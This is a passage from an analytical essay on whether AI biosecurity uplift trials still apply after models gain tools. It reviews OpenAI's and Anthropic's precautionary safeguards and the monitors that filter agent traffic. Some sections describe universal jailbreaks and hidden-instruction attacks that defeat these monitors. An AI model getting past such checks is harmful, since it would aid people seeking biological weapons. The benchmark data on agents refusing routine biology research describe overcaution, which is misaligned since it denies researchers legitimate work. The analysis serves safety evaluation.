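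## The view that an older result can be carried forward under stated conditions

People who hold a less strict view distinguish between a longer message allowance and a new agent. They accept an old trial as evidence about a new product if the developer states what must be true for the result to carry over and gives reasons to believe those conditions hold. How much the developer has to show depends mainly on whether the trial found uplift.

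### Positive results last longer than null results

Suppose a trial finds that an AI system greatly helps novices, and the developer then adds web browsing. Users can ignore browsing if it doesn't help them, so they should do at least as well as the trial's participants did, and the old result still holds as a minimum.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a good example. In that study, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Even the lower end of the interval is a large effect. If the developers of those models added code execution, nobody would need a new trial to conclude that the updated products help novices with such problems. A new trial would be needed only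 to measure how much more they help.

The minimum holds only if safeguards have not tightened and the developer has not moved the model to a plan that few people can buy. A new feature can also hinder users, as happened at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. While designing a small trial there, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text, and ChatGPT often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Users who can switch such a feature off lose little, so this exception matters less than a change in safeguards.

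A null result does not by itself carry forward to newer tools. Novices who gained nothing from a chat model might gain a lot from an agent, and the old trial's success rates alone don't show how large that gain could be. The developer needs another reason to think the gain is limited. This could be an obstacle that the new tools can't remove, or a wide gap between the trial's upper bound and the level at which the safety claim would fail.

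### When hands-on skill sets the limit

The bottleneck argument is that better advice will add little if beginners fail because they lack hands-on skill. The argument depends on one condition that is easy to miss.

Suppose success requires knowing what to do and then physically doing it. Let *k* be the share of the control group who get the knowledge part right, and *h* the share of those who also manage the hands-on part. The control group's success rate is *k* × *h*. Perfect advice raises *k* to 100% but doesn't change *h*, so the success rate can't exceed *h*, and uplift can't exceed 1/*k*.

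In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. If 66% of them had known what to do and 10% of those had managed it, perfect advice would have raised the success rate to 10%, a 1.5-fold uplift. If 10% had known what to do and 66% of those had managed it, perfect advice would have raised the rate to 66%, a tenfold uplift. Both cases give 6.6%, so the success rate alone can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. A developer who relies on a bottleneck therefore has to show that most people already know what to do without AI, not only that laboratory work is hard. The 2025 trial doesn't clearly meet that condition, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that many participants were working from wrong advice.

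### How hard tacit knowledge is to acquire

The bottleneck argument also depends on *h* staying low, and experts disagree about that. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone more experienced. Written instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so on this account finding them faster changes little.

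Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, adds that teams and organisations hold knowledge that no single member has. In her main example, the Soviet anthrax programme, staff at a plant in Kazakhstan had detailed instructions and samples from the institute that designed the weapon. Production still took them five years, and they succeeded only after the institute's scientists came to work beside them. The case is strong evidence that documents are not enough for industrial production. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a user can ask an AI model, unlike a document, about a problem that has just come up. It is also weaker evidence about uplift trials, because their tasks are far smaller.

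SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, replied to this argument in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. As evidence that such skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022,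 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, each year.

Defenders of the bottleneck can answer that most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. The 2025 trial is a closer test of people learning alone. Among participants without AI, 78% managed pipetting and 55% managed cell culture within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be much harder for them because people usually learn it from a mentor. These success rates support SecureBio's estimates for single skills. But very few participants completed all three core tasks, which supports the defenders, although they can't attribute all of those failures to poor manual skill.

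The trial is therefore better evidence that hands-on work slows beginners down than that it stops them for good. A developer can reasonably rely on this bottleneck when making claims about people with a few weeks to spare, but the argument is much weaker for an attacker willing to practise for a year.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, they warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian terrorist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, he had no real scientific training and learned from the internet. According to the same commentary, Brent and McKelvey propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate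 capabilities that a model might be able to explain in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about laboratory work with viruses and judged the guidance accurate. However, no beginner tried the guidance in a laboratory, and participants in the 2025 trial had newer models but showed no significant gain in completed tasks.

New tools may also raise *h* directly. Olvera expects automated equipment and live video feedback to gradually lower the barrier, although today's automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new job. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI, then hands it over to trained staff or a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments to order. In that case, the physical obstacles in the 2025 trial would largely disappear.

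*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents already turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still prepared and restocked materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and the researchers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. Even so, a developer that connects its product to such a laboratory can no longer treat hands-on skill as a fixed limit, whereas adding web search to a chatbot leaves that limit mostly in place.

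### Arguing from the margin

A developer without a convincing bottleneck may still have a result far enough below the threshold at which its safety claim would fail. Suppose, using an invented threshold, that the claim would fail only if a product made novices five times as likely to succeed. The upper bound in the 2025 trial was 2.62, so the new tools would have to multiply success by a further 5 / 2.62, or about 1.9, before the claim failed.

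That figure is the upper bound for completing all three core tasks. The pooled estimate for a single typical task happens to have the same upper bound, but a developer can't use it for a claim about a series of tasks, because uplift on single tasks can compound. If AI multiplied the success rate on each of five consecutive tasks by 1.42, the pooled best estimate, and people passed or failed each task independently, the success rate for the whole series would rise 5.8-fold. That is above the invented threshold, even though the uplift on each task is well below it.

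The calculation also assumes that the trial's participants and tasks resemble those in the claim. Nearly all the participants were beginners, so 2.62 is not an upper bound for trained biologists, who may know which questions to ask and which answers to reject. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, so if AI helps more with setting up a project than with lab work, the trial missed the larger effect.

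The margin also depends on elicitation, the effort that participants put into getting the best out of the models. If people with more practice would have had 1.5 times the uplift, the remaining margin falls from 1.9 to about 1.3, which a modest tool could eliminate.

The developer also needs evidence that the new tools multiply success by less than the margin, perhaps from a small study comparing people on the old and new configurations. Suppose that study estimates that the tools multiply success by 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.0. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 5.2, so the claim fails. But both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the usual method of combining them gives an upper limit of about 3.7, and the claim holds. Because the choice of method can decide the outcome, the developer should commit to one before running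 the comparison.

### Bounding the effect of an updated model

The margin argument needs a separate estimate of the update's effect. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask how much researchers can learn about an updated model from the original trial alone. Their main examples are medical. A program reads a patient's vital signs and either alerts the clinician or stays silent. A trial randomly assigns hospitals to one of several programs or to none. After the developer updates the program, researchers want to know how patients would fare under the new version.

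Researchers can run the new program on data from the original trial's patients to see which of them would have triggered an alert. They then look for programs in the trial that gave the same output for similar patients. If one of these performed as well overall as the new program, its patients' outcomes serve as the estimate for the new program. If the only match performed worse, its patients' outcomes give a lower limit, because clinicians should respond at least as well to the same alert from a more reliable program. A match that performed better gives an upper limit. If no program in the trial gave that output, the outcome could lie anywhere between the worst and best possible.

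Averaging over all patients gives the central result:

L(π) ≤ E[Y(π)] ≤ U(π)

Here π is the new program, E[Y(π)] is the average outcome if hospitals used it, and L and U are the lower and upper limits that researchers calculate from the old trial. Chen and Oberst prove the inequality under these conditions:

- The program affects patients only through its outputs and its overall performance.
- For a given output, better overall performance never makes an outcome worse.
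- A neutral output, such as staying silent, leads to the same outcome however well the program performs, so data from hospitals without a program can stand in for it.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

If the trial included at least two programs that performed differently, researchers can test the second and third conditions by comparing patients for whom both programs gave the same output. This test can disprove a condition, but it can't prove that the condition will hold for every future program. Chen and Oberst also prove that nobody can narrow the limits without assuming more.

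The limits can be wide. Suppose the new program matches an equally good program from the trial in 80% of cases, and 10% of those cases succeeded. The lower limit counts the unmatched 20% as failures, which gives 8%, and the upper limit counts them as successes, which gives 28%.

In a misuse trial, success means completing the harmful task, so a safety claim depends on the upper limit on the success rate. A new model usually performs better than the models in the old trial. Each matching answer then comes from a weaker model and gives only a lower limit, and the upper limit for those cases is 100%. Neutral outputs are the exception. If a refusal counts as neutral, data from the control group supply the estimate wherever the new model refuses. For a better model that answers freely, the old trial gives a lower limit but no useful upper limit, the same asymmetry between positive and null results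 as in the browsing example.

Chatbots fit the method badly even when the new model is no better than the old one. Chen and Oberst assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input, and their examples have only a few possible outputs. A chatbot can answer the same question in countless ways. The user's next question also depends on the last answer, so after the first exchange the old transcripts don't show what people would have asked the new model. Agents make this worse because each action changes the files or web pages they work with next. Almost every case would lack a match, so the limits would be close to 0% and 100%.

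Researchers could look for coarser matches by classing answers as right, wrong or refused at each important decision in a task. They would have to assume that all right answers help a beginner equally, even though a clear explanation helps more than a page of jargon.

The paper's advice on design is easier to apply. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models that differ in their outputs and performance, so that a later version is more likely to match one already tested. Researchers would have to assign participants to models at random, which Active Site did not do. Each model would also have fewer participants.

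In a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, Chen and Oberst also found that the most accurate updated program did not save the most lives. The most accurate program raised alerts for patients who were already obviously in danger, while a less accurate one raised them for patients who stood to gain more. By the same reasoning, a model's higher score on biology questions may mean little extra uplift if the new correct answers concern steps that novices already manage, but a great deal if they concern the step where most people get stuck.

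### Why records of each step travel better

A developer with a record of each step can work out the highest success rate each new tool could produce. Suppose a task has three steps, and 90%, 20% and 50% of the control group participants who reach each step pass it, so 9% finish. In the AI group, 25% pass the middle step and the other rates are the same, so about 11% finish. A new tool that helps only with the first step could raise the success rate to 12.5% at most, or 1.4 times the control group's rate. One that takes over the middle step could raise it to 45%, or five times the control group's rate.

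The overall rates are 9% and 11% in both cases. The ceilings are approximate, because people who pass a step only with the tool's help may do worse at the next than people who passed unaided.

The Los Alamos pilot shows what such records look like. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly gave five of them ChatGPT's o1 model as well as the internet. They encouraged this group to use ChatGPT's deep research feature. The task was a common three-day procedure with safe materials. On the first attempt, the numbers who passed each day, out of those who reached it, were:

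| Stage | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

Three people with AI and one without it finished. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three of the first group and two of the second. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the pilot does not show how many beginners would succeed alone. But in the daily figures, most of the difficulty and most of the gap between the groups came on the second day. A researcher assessing a later product would first check whether its new tools help with that day's work.

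Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, including how they use the system and the mistakes they make at each stage. Their observation about the imaginary red button, for example, revealed a specific fault that a later model could fix, and switching to o1 with deep research seemed to fix it.

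They also recommend splitting a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that people who got stuck early would still provide data on the later steps.

The case for description is persuasive as advice on what to record, but less persuasive as a reason to give up on statistics. A developer can learn from a description which tools would matter and why. But to show that uplift stays below a stated level, the developer also needs an upper bound, and five people per group are too few to produce a useful one. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, but reject the idea that one trial could serve as a lasting baseline, since even a change to the user interface could raise or lower uplift.

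### Conditions for carrying a result forward

A developer that wants to apply an old trial to a new product can check it against these conditions:

- If the trial found substantial uplift, access has not narrowed and safeguards have not tightened. The old figure then stands as a minimum, because users can ignore tools that don't help them.
- If the trial gave a null result, the safety claim names the level of uplift at which it would fail, and the trial's upper bound lies below that level. Without both numbers there is no margin to calculate.
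- Evidence from the old and new configurations shows that the added tools use up less than the margin, after allowing for error in both studies.
- The participants, tasks and skill in using AI match those in the claim, or the developer has reduced the margin to allow for the differences. For a claim about a whole project, the upper bound covers the series of tasks and not just one of them.
- If the argument relies on a bottleneck, records of each step show that people without AI already get most of the knowledge part right, and the new product can't do the hands-on work or pass it to someone who can. The claim also covers only attackers with about as much time as the participants had.
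- If the new model performs better than every model in the trial, the developer has evidence for a ceiling beyond the old success rates, because under Chen and Oberst's conditions those rates give only a floor.

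## The view that safeguards should not wait for a trial

A developer about to launch an agent will rarely have evidence for all of these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this problem in 2025, and each chose to act as if its new product might already have crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The developer then argues that its safeguards keep people from getting much help from the AI, rather than that the AI can't help a beginner much.

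The case for doing so is a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that the product has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm to expect if it has and nothing protects it, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The safeguards are worth having if:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

As an invented example, suppose *L* is 1,000 times *C* and the safeguards prevent half the harm. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.2%. No trial so far could lower *p* to that level. Someone who saw a 50% chance that AI tripled the odds of success would still put it at about 14% after seeing the results of the 2025 laboratory trial.

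### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research with the remote visual browser of an earlier agent, Operator. It also had a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connectors to outside data such as Google Drive. It ran on a new model from the same family as o3.

OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry at launch. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

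In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, as medium risk, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices meaningfully. In April it repeated the warning for o3 itself, but its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results, still placed o3 below High. The tests showed that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, a risk OpenAI considered limited because such experts already know a great deal.

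In July OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each product only with the one before it. If five updates in a row each multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.2, that chance would rise about 2.5-fold, though no single comparison would look alarming.

The agent's scores on OpenAI's own biology tests were not dramatic:

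| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on five stages of creating a threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | All models beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 open questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |

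The protocol questions also show how easily such comparisons can change. In April, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with browsing and without safeguards scored 43%, just above the median expert. By July, OpenAI had done more to stop models from looking up the answers, and o3 scored below the median expert.

Outside experts found more reasons for concern. Eight people from SecureBio tried a version without safeguards. They rated it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining many sources, which they thought would be particularly useful to an attacker. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience the most, and thought undergraduates would still lack practical skill and judgement. They also believed some of its errors could set a semi-experienced person back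 by months.

### Separating the tools from the training

Readers of the system card cannot tell how much of the agent's improvement came from its tools, because OpenAI's biology tests mostly compare o3 with browsing against the finished agent, which differed in both training and tools. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to test both o3 and the new model, each with the old tools and with the new ones.

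SecureBio's results are the best clue. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model with different weaknesses. But the agent failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had chosen in a similar way, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Searching seems to have helped, but the gain could have come from the search tools themselves or from training the model to use them well.

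The product also changed while SecureBio was testing it. Partway through, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, but those scores came from a configuration that SecureBio had not set out to test.

OpenAI did not extend its caution to cybersecurity. In tests without browsing, the agent performed about as well as o3, and OpenAI kept its cybersecurity rating below High.

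### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. Under its rules, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against persistent attempts at misuse. To guard against misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons.

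According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready and to improve them in use. Under Anthropic's rules, as the report describes them, the higher level applies both to a model that has reached the threshold and to one that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it.

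One source of evidence was an uplift trial that Anthropic describes in its system card for the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, along with the Research tools and extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Both trials of January 2024 lacked these features.

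| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The statistics support this caution, because the upper bound for Opus 4 is well above 2.8 whether the plus-or-minus figures are 95% intervals (roughly 4.4) or standard deviations (about 3.6).

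The trial was much less able to show that a model *had* crossed the upper mark. Because the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The scores were also grades for written plans, not rates of success, and every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Expert testers reported substantially greater risk in parts of the process. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it carried out as an agent. A score below 0.5 would have ruled the risk out, and one above 0.8 would have ruled it in. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic said that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold, and that it might return Opus 4 to the lower level if further tests justified that.

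Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the lower level straight away. The trial had tested an earlier and probably weaker version, but Anthropic did not expect the difference to change its decision. It therefore relied on an earlier result for Sonnet 4 on the same day that it took precautions in the other case.

### Building safeguards before a trial shows the need

In his post for METR, Righetti distinguishes when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. He estimates that recent classifiers for biological and similar weapons took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that started only after a trial had found a danger would have to delay its product or release it with safeguards untested in use.

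Waiting for a trial could delay safeguards by many months. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent three weeks into Active Site's laboratory trial, and the results came out seven months later. If OpenAI had waited for the results and they had shown large uplift, it would then have needed several more months to build its classifiers.

The precautions may have been necessary despite the trial's null result, because the result did not rule out a 2.6-fold increase and participants may not have had the agent. OpenAI had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards while continuing to invest in laboratory studies. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without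 such safeguards would be "deeply irresponsible".

Righetti's proposal is less strict than acting on every suspicion. He wants trials about twice a year and would accept some extra risk between them, provided that misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. A developer can't tighten safeguards once people have downloaded a model's weights, so its last chance to take precautions is when it decides whether to release them.

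### What a claim about safeguards rests on

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Two automated monitors check the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. A fast classifier flags anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans people who try to misuse the product.

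The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in deliberately difficult examples. If its misses were independent, someone who needed ten such answers would get all ten less than once in ten million attempts. But a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards whatever the question, could let all ten through. This is why both companies concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, and why an OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) said the company needed "near perfection".

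OpenAI also ran a small uplift test with the safeguards on. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on known biological threats, one with search engines and other non-AI resources and one with the agent. On the first threat, the average score was 45% without the agent and 51% with it. On the second, it was 38% without the agent and 37% with it.

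OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counted as large, and found no evidence that it was (p = 0.95 and 0.99). That null result alone would be weak support for OpenAI's claim, but testing the same data for an effect below 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is reasonable support. The gain on the first threat could still be as high as 15 percentage points. The result also applies only to the protected product, so it doesn't show what the agent could do if someone got past the safeguards.

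### The cost to legitimate research

Researchers who want to use these products bear much of the burden of precaution. OpenAI set its monitor to catch as much as possible, and about 35% of what it flagged in the difficult examples was harmless. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes an Anthropic safety leader as saying the company accepts "some over-refusal".

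LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports results on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a set of 107 tasks by 14 experts. Depending on the model, AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks that concealed a threat. Models tended to refuse legitimate work more often than the constructed threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) attributes this to refusals following the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it, so a flagged keyword can stop harmless work while a hazard inside a data file goes unnoticed. In the inequality, *C* can therefore be high while *e* is low. The tenfold range on routine tasks suggests that developers could make their agents refuse much less often.

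Refusals can also send people to other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* reports that two researchers got good answers from models with downloadable weights after Claude Opus 5.5 declined their question about clinical research. One of the researchers, an expert in the subject, gave 85% to an answer from one of these models that cost five cents, and 75% to an answer from Opus 5 that cost $2.15. An attacker could switch models just as easily, and one company's safeguards would then prevent less harm.

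Supporters of precaution answer that refusals can be narrower. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals, argues for targeting the information most relevant to misuse, rather than blocking broad areas of biology or allowing nearly everything. Righetti expects early use to help, because developers can learn from customers' complaints. Anthropic reports that it cut false alarms significantly between its research classifiers and the version it launched with Opus 4. Sixteen months later, the same two researchers found that refusals had become less of a problem overall, but that Opus 5.5 looked like a step backwards.

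Developers can also exempt people they trust. Anthropic lifts some of its classifiers for vetted organisations with which it already has a relationship. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026 (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026), and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to trusted developers who work on biological defence. Such exemptions help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers. Vetting is also difficult. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), Anthropic disrupted several cases in which scientists used Claude for research that might aid weapons development, but could not determine whether the work was legitimate.

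### The incentive to keep measuring

A developer that has already applied its strongest safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial, since even an alarming result might not change what it does. Its classifications also become less informative. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High, mainly for "organizational readiness" ahead of later updates. SecureBio had found the model about as capable as o3, scoring 41.4% on a virology test to o3's 42.0%. OpenAI had placed o3 below High four months earlier, so outsiders can't infer from the two labels which model was more dangerous.

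People deciding on safeguards have little evidence besides uplift trials. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that models quickly reach top scores on the public biology benchmarks, and that developers reveal little about most of their other tests.

Precaution can also give developers a reason to measure uplift. Safeguards use computing power and annoy customers, so a company gains if a trial shows that it can relax them. The company also needs to know how effective the safeguards must be. Safeguards that stop 95% of attackers may be enough if the model raises a novice's chance of success by half, but not if the model raises it tenfold. These reasons don't guarantee that anyone will run a trial. A developer could answer the objection more convincingly by setting a date for the trial when it applies the safeguards.

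### Safeguard tests also go out of date

Testing safeguards instead of running an uplift trial doesn't solve the problem of changing products. A new tool gives attackers another route, and a monitor that works on chat may miss dangerous content in a file or a chain of actions. Before the GPT-5 launch, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through its connectors by hiding instructions in the material it read. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. The attacks did not involve biology, but each connector was a route that an older test of the chatbot alone could not have covered.

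Both companies relied partly on tests of older configurations. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers while they were running on Sonnet 3.7. For the ChatGPT agent launch, the UK AI Security Institute started by testing o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI then patched them.

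As with positive and null uplift results, an attack that worked on the old product is a good reason to suspect the new one, but a failure to break the old product is weak evidence that the new one is secure. Safeguard tests are faster than uplift trials, however. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in ChatGPT agent in 40 hours over two weeks, and Anthropic expects to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. A developer can repeat work on that scale whenever it adds an important tool, which it can't do with an eight-week laboratory trial.

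## Does adding tools change how much people are helped?

Whether a developer needs to repeat a trial after adding a tool depends on how much the tool changes what people achieve. A trial can measure this directly by giving two randomly chosen groups the same model and only one of them the tool. RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Active Site instead compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so none of their trials isolates a tool's effect. Most of the other evidence is indirect, and much of it mixes the effect of tools with that of better models.

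### Where participants in the 2025 trial went wrong

Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial did about as well without AI as with it, and one explanation was that beginners lacked the hands-on skill to use the models' advice. A reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, weakens this explanation. It examined the molecular cloning task, in which participants joined pieces of DNA. Before starting the physical work, they had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This required no manual skill, because the sequences contained enough information to work out the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model with enough context to get it right, and they could check each participant's choice in the laboratory notebooks.

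The original scoring made the choice look easy. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Since only 12 succeeded, the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including some wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues rescored everyone by what they used in their last attempt:

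| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve of the 56 people with the right materials (21%) succeeded under the original scoring, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) under the new scoring. The other 31 people who requested materials attempted something that could not have worked, however good their technique.

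About half of those who started this step did not know what to do, which is a problem for the bottleneck argument because it requires most people to know already. However, the rescoring covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether the models' advice was worse than what the control group found by searching the web.

### What correct advice might have been worth

If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had managed the physical work, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, a ratio of about 1.8. Better advice on a single decision could therefore raise uplift above the trial's upper bound for this task, 1.69, because that bound applies only to the advice the models actually gave.

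The figure of 25 is an illustration, not a forecast. The 29 people who made a workable choice may have been more able or more careful than the other 31, and so also better at the physical work. If the other 31 had succeeded at half the rate, the total would have been about 18 and the ratio about 1.3. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% interval is about 26% to 59%, which corresponds to 15 to 36 successes among 60 people.

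The estimate could also be too low. Some of the 29 may have chosen correctly only after failed attempts, and correct advice at the start would have left them more time to practise. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right materials, and they conclude that model mistakes may explain part of the low uplift.

### A better model or a better tool

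The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined avoided several of these mistakes and coped much better with poorly written prompts, which matters because beginners often don't know which details to include. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the mid-2025 models gave less help than a current "text-based source" could have. That wording suggests a model that gives written answers, although such a model may still run code before it replies. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that newer models give better advice, but it does not show how much tools contributed.

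Code execution could have helped on this step even with an older model. Language models tend to make errors when they compare long strings of letters, while a short program can compare them exactly. According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT agent scored perfectly in nearly every run of a related SecureBio test, which required writing code to design DNA fragments, so at least one product could do this kind of work in the summer of 2025. But SecureBio's testers specified the task properly, which a beginner might not have done, and the trial's participants may not have had the agent.

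Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the participants' original prompts to a 2025 model and a 2026 model, each with and without code execution. If the 2025 model chose correctly once it could run code, the tool alone would have been enough to fix the error. If only the 2026 model chose correctly, with or without code, the improvement would have come from the model. This test would work best for the first answer in each conversation, because different advice would have led people to ask different follow-up questions.

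### Why gains were larger on computer-based tasks

Beginners gained far more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each, with or without AI as assigned. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

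The AI group could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. The group could also make one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a detailed report. People working without AI could search the web, but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

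AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had the internet but no AI. Scale Labs reports the largest gaps on longer and more complex tasks.

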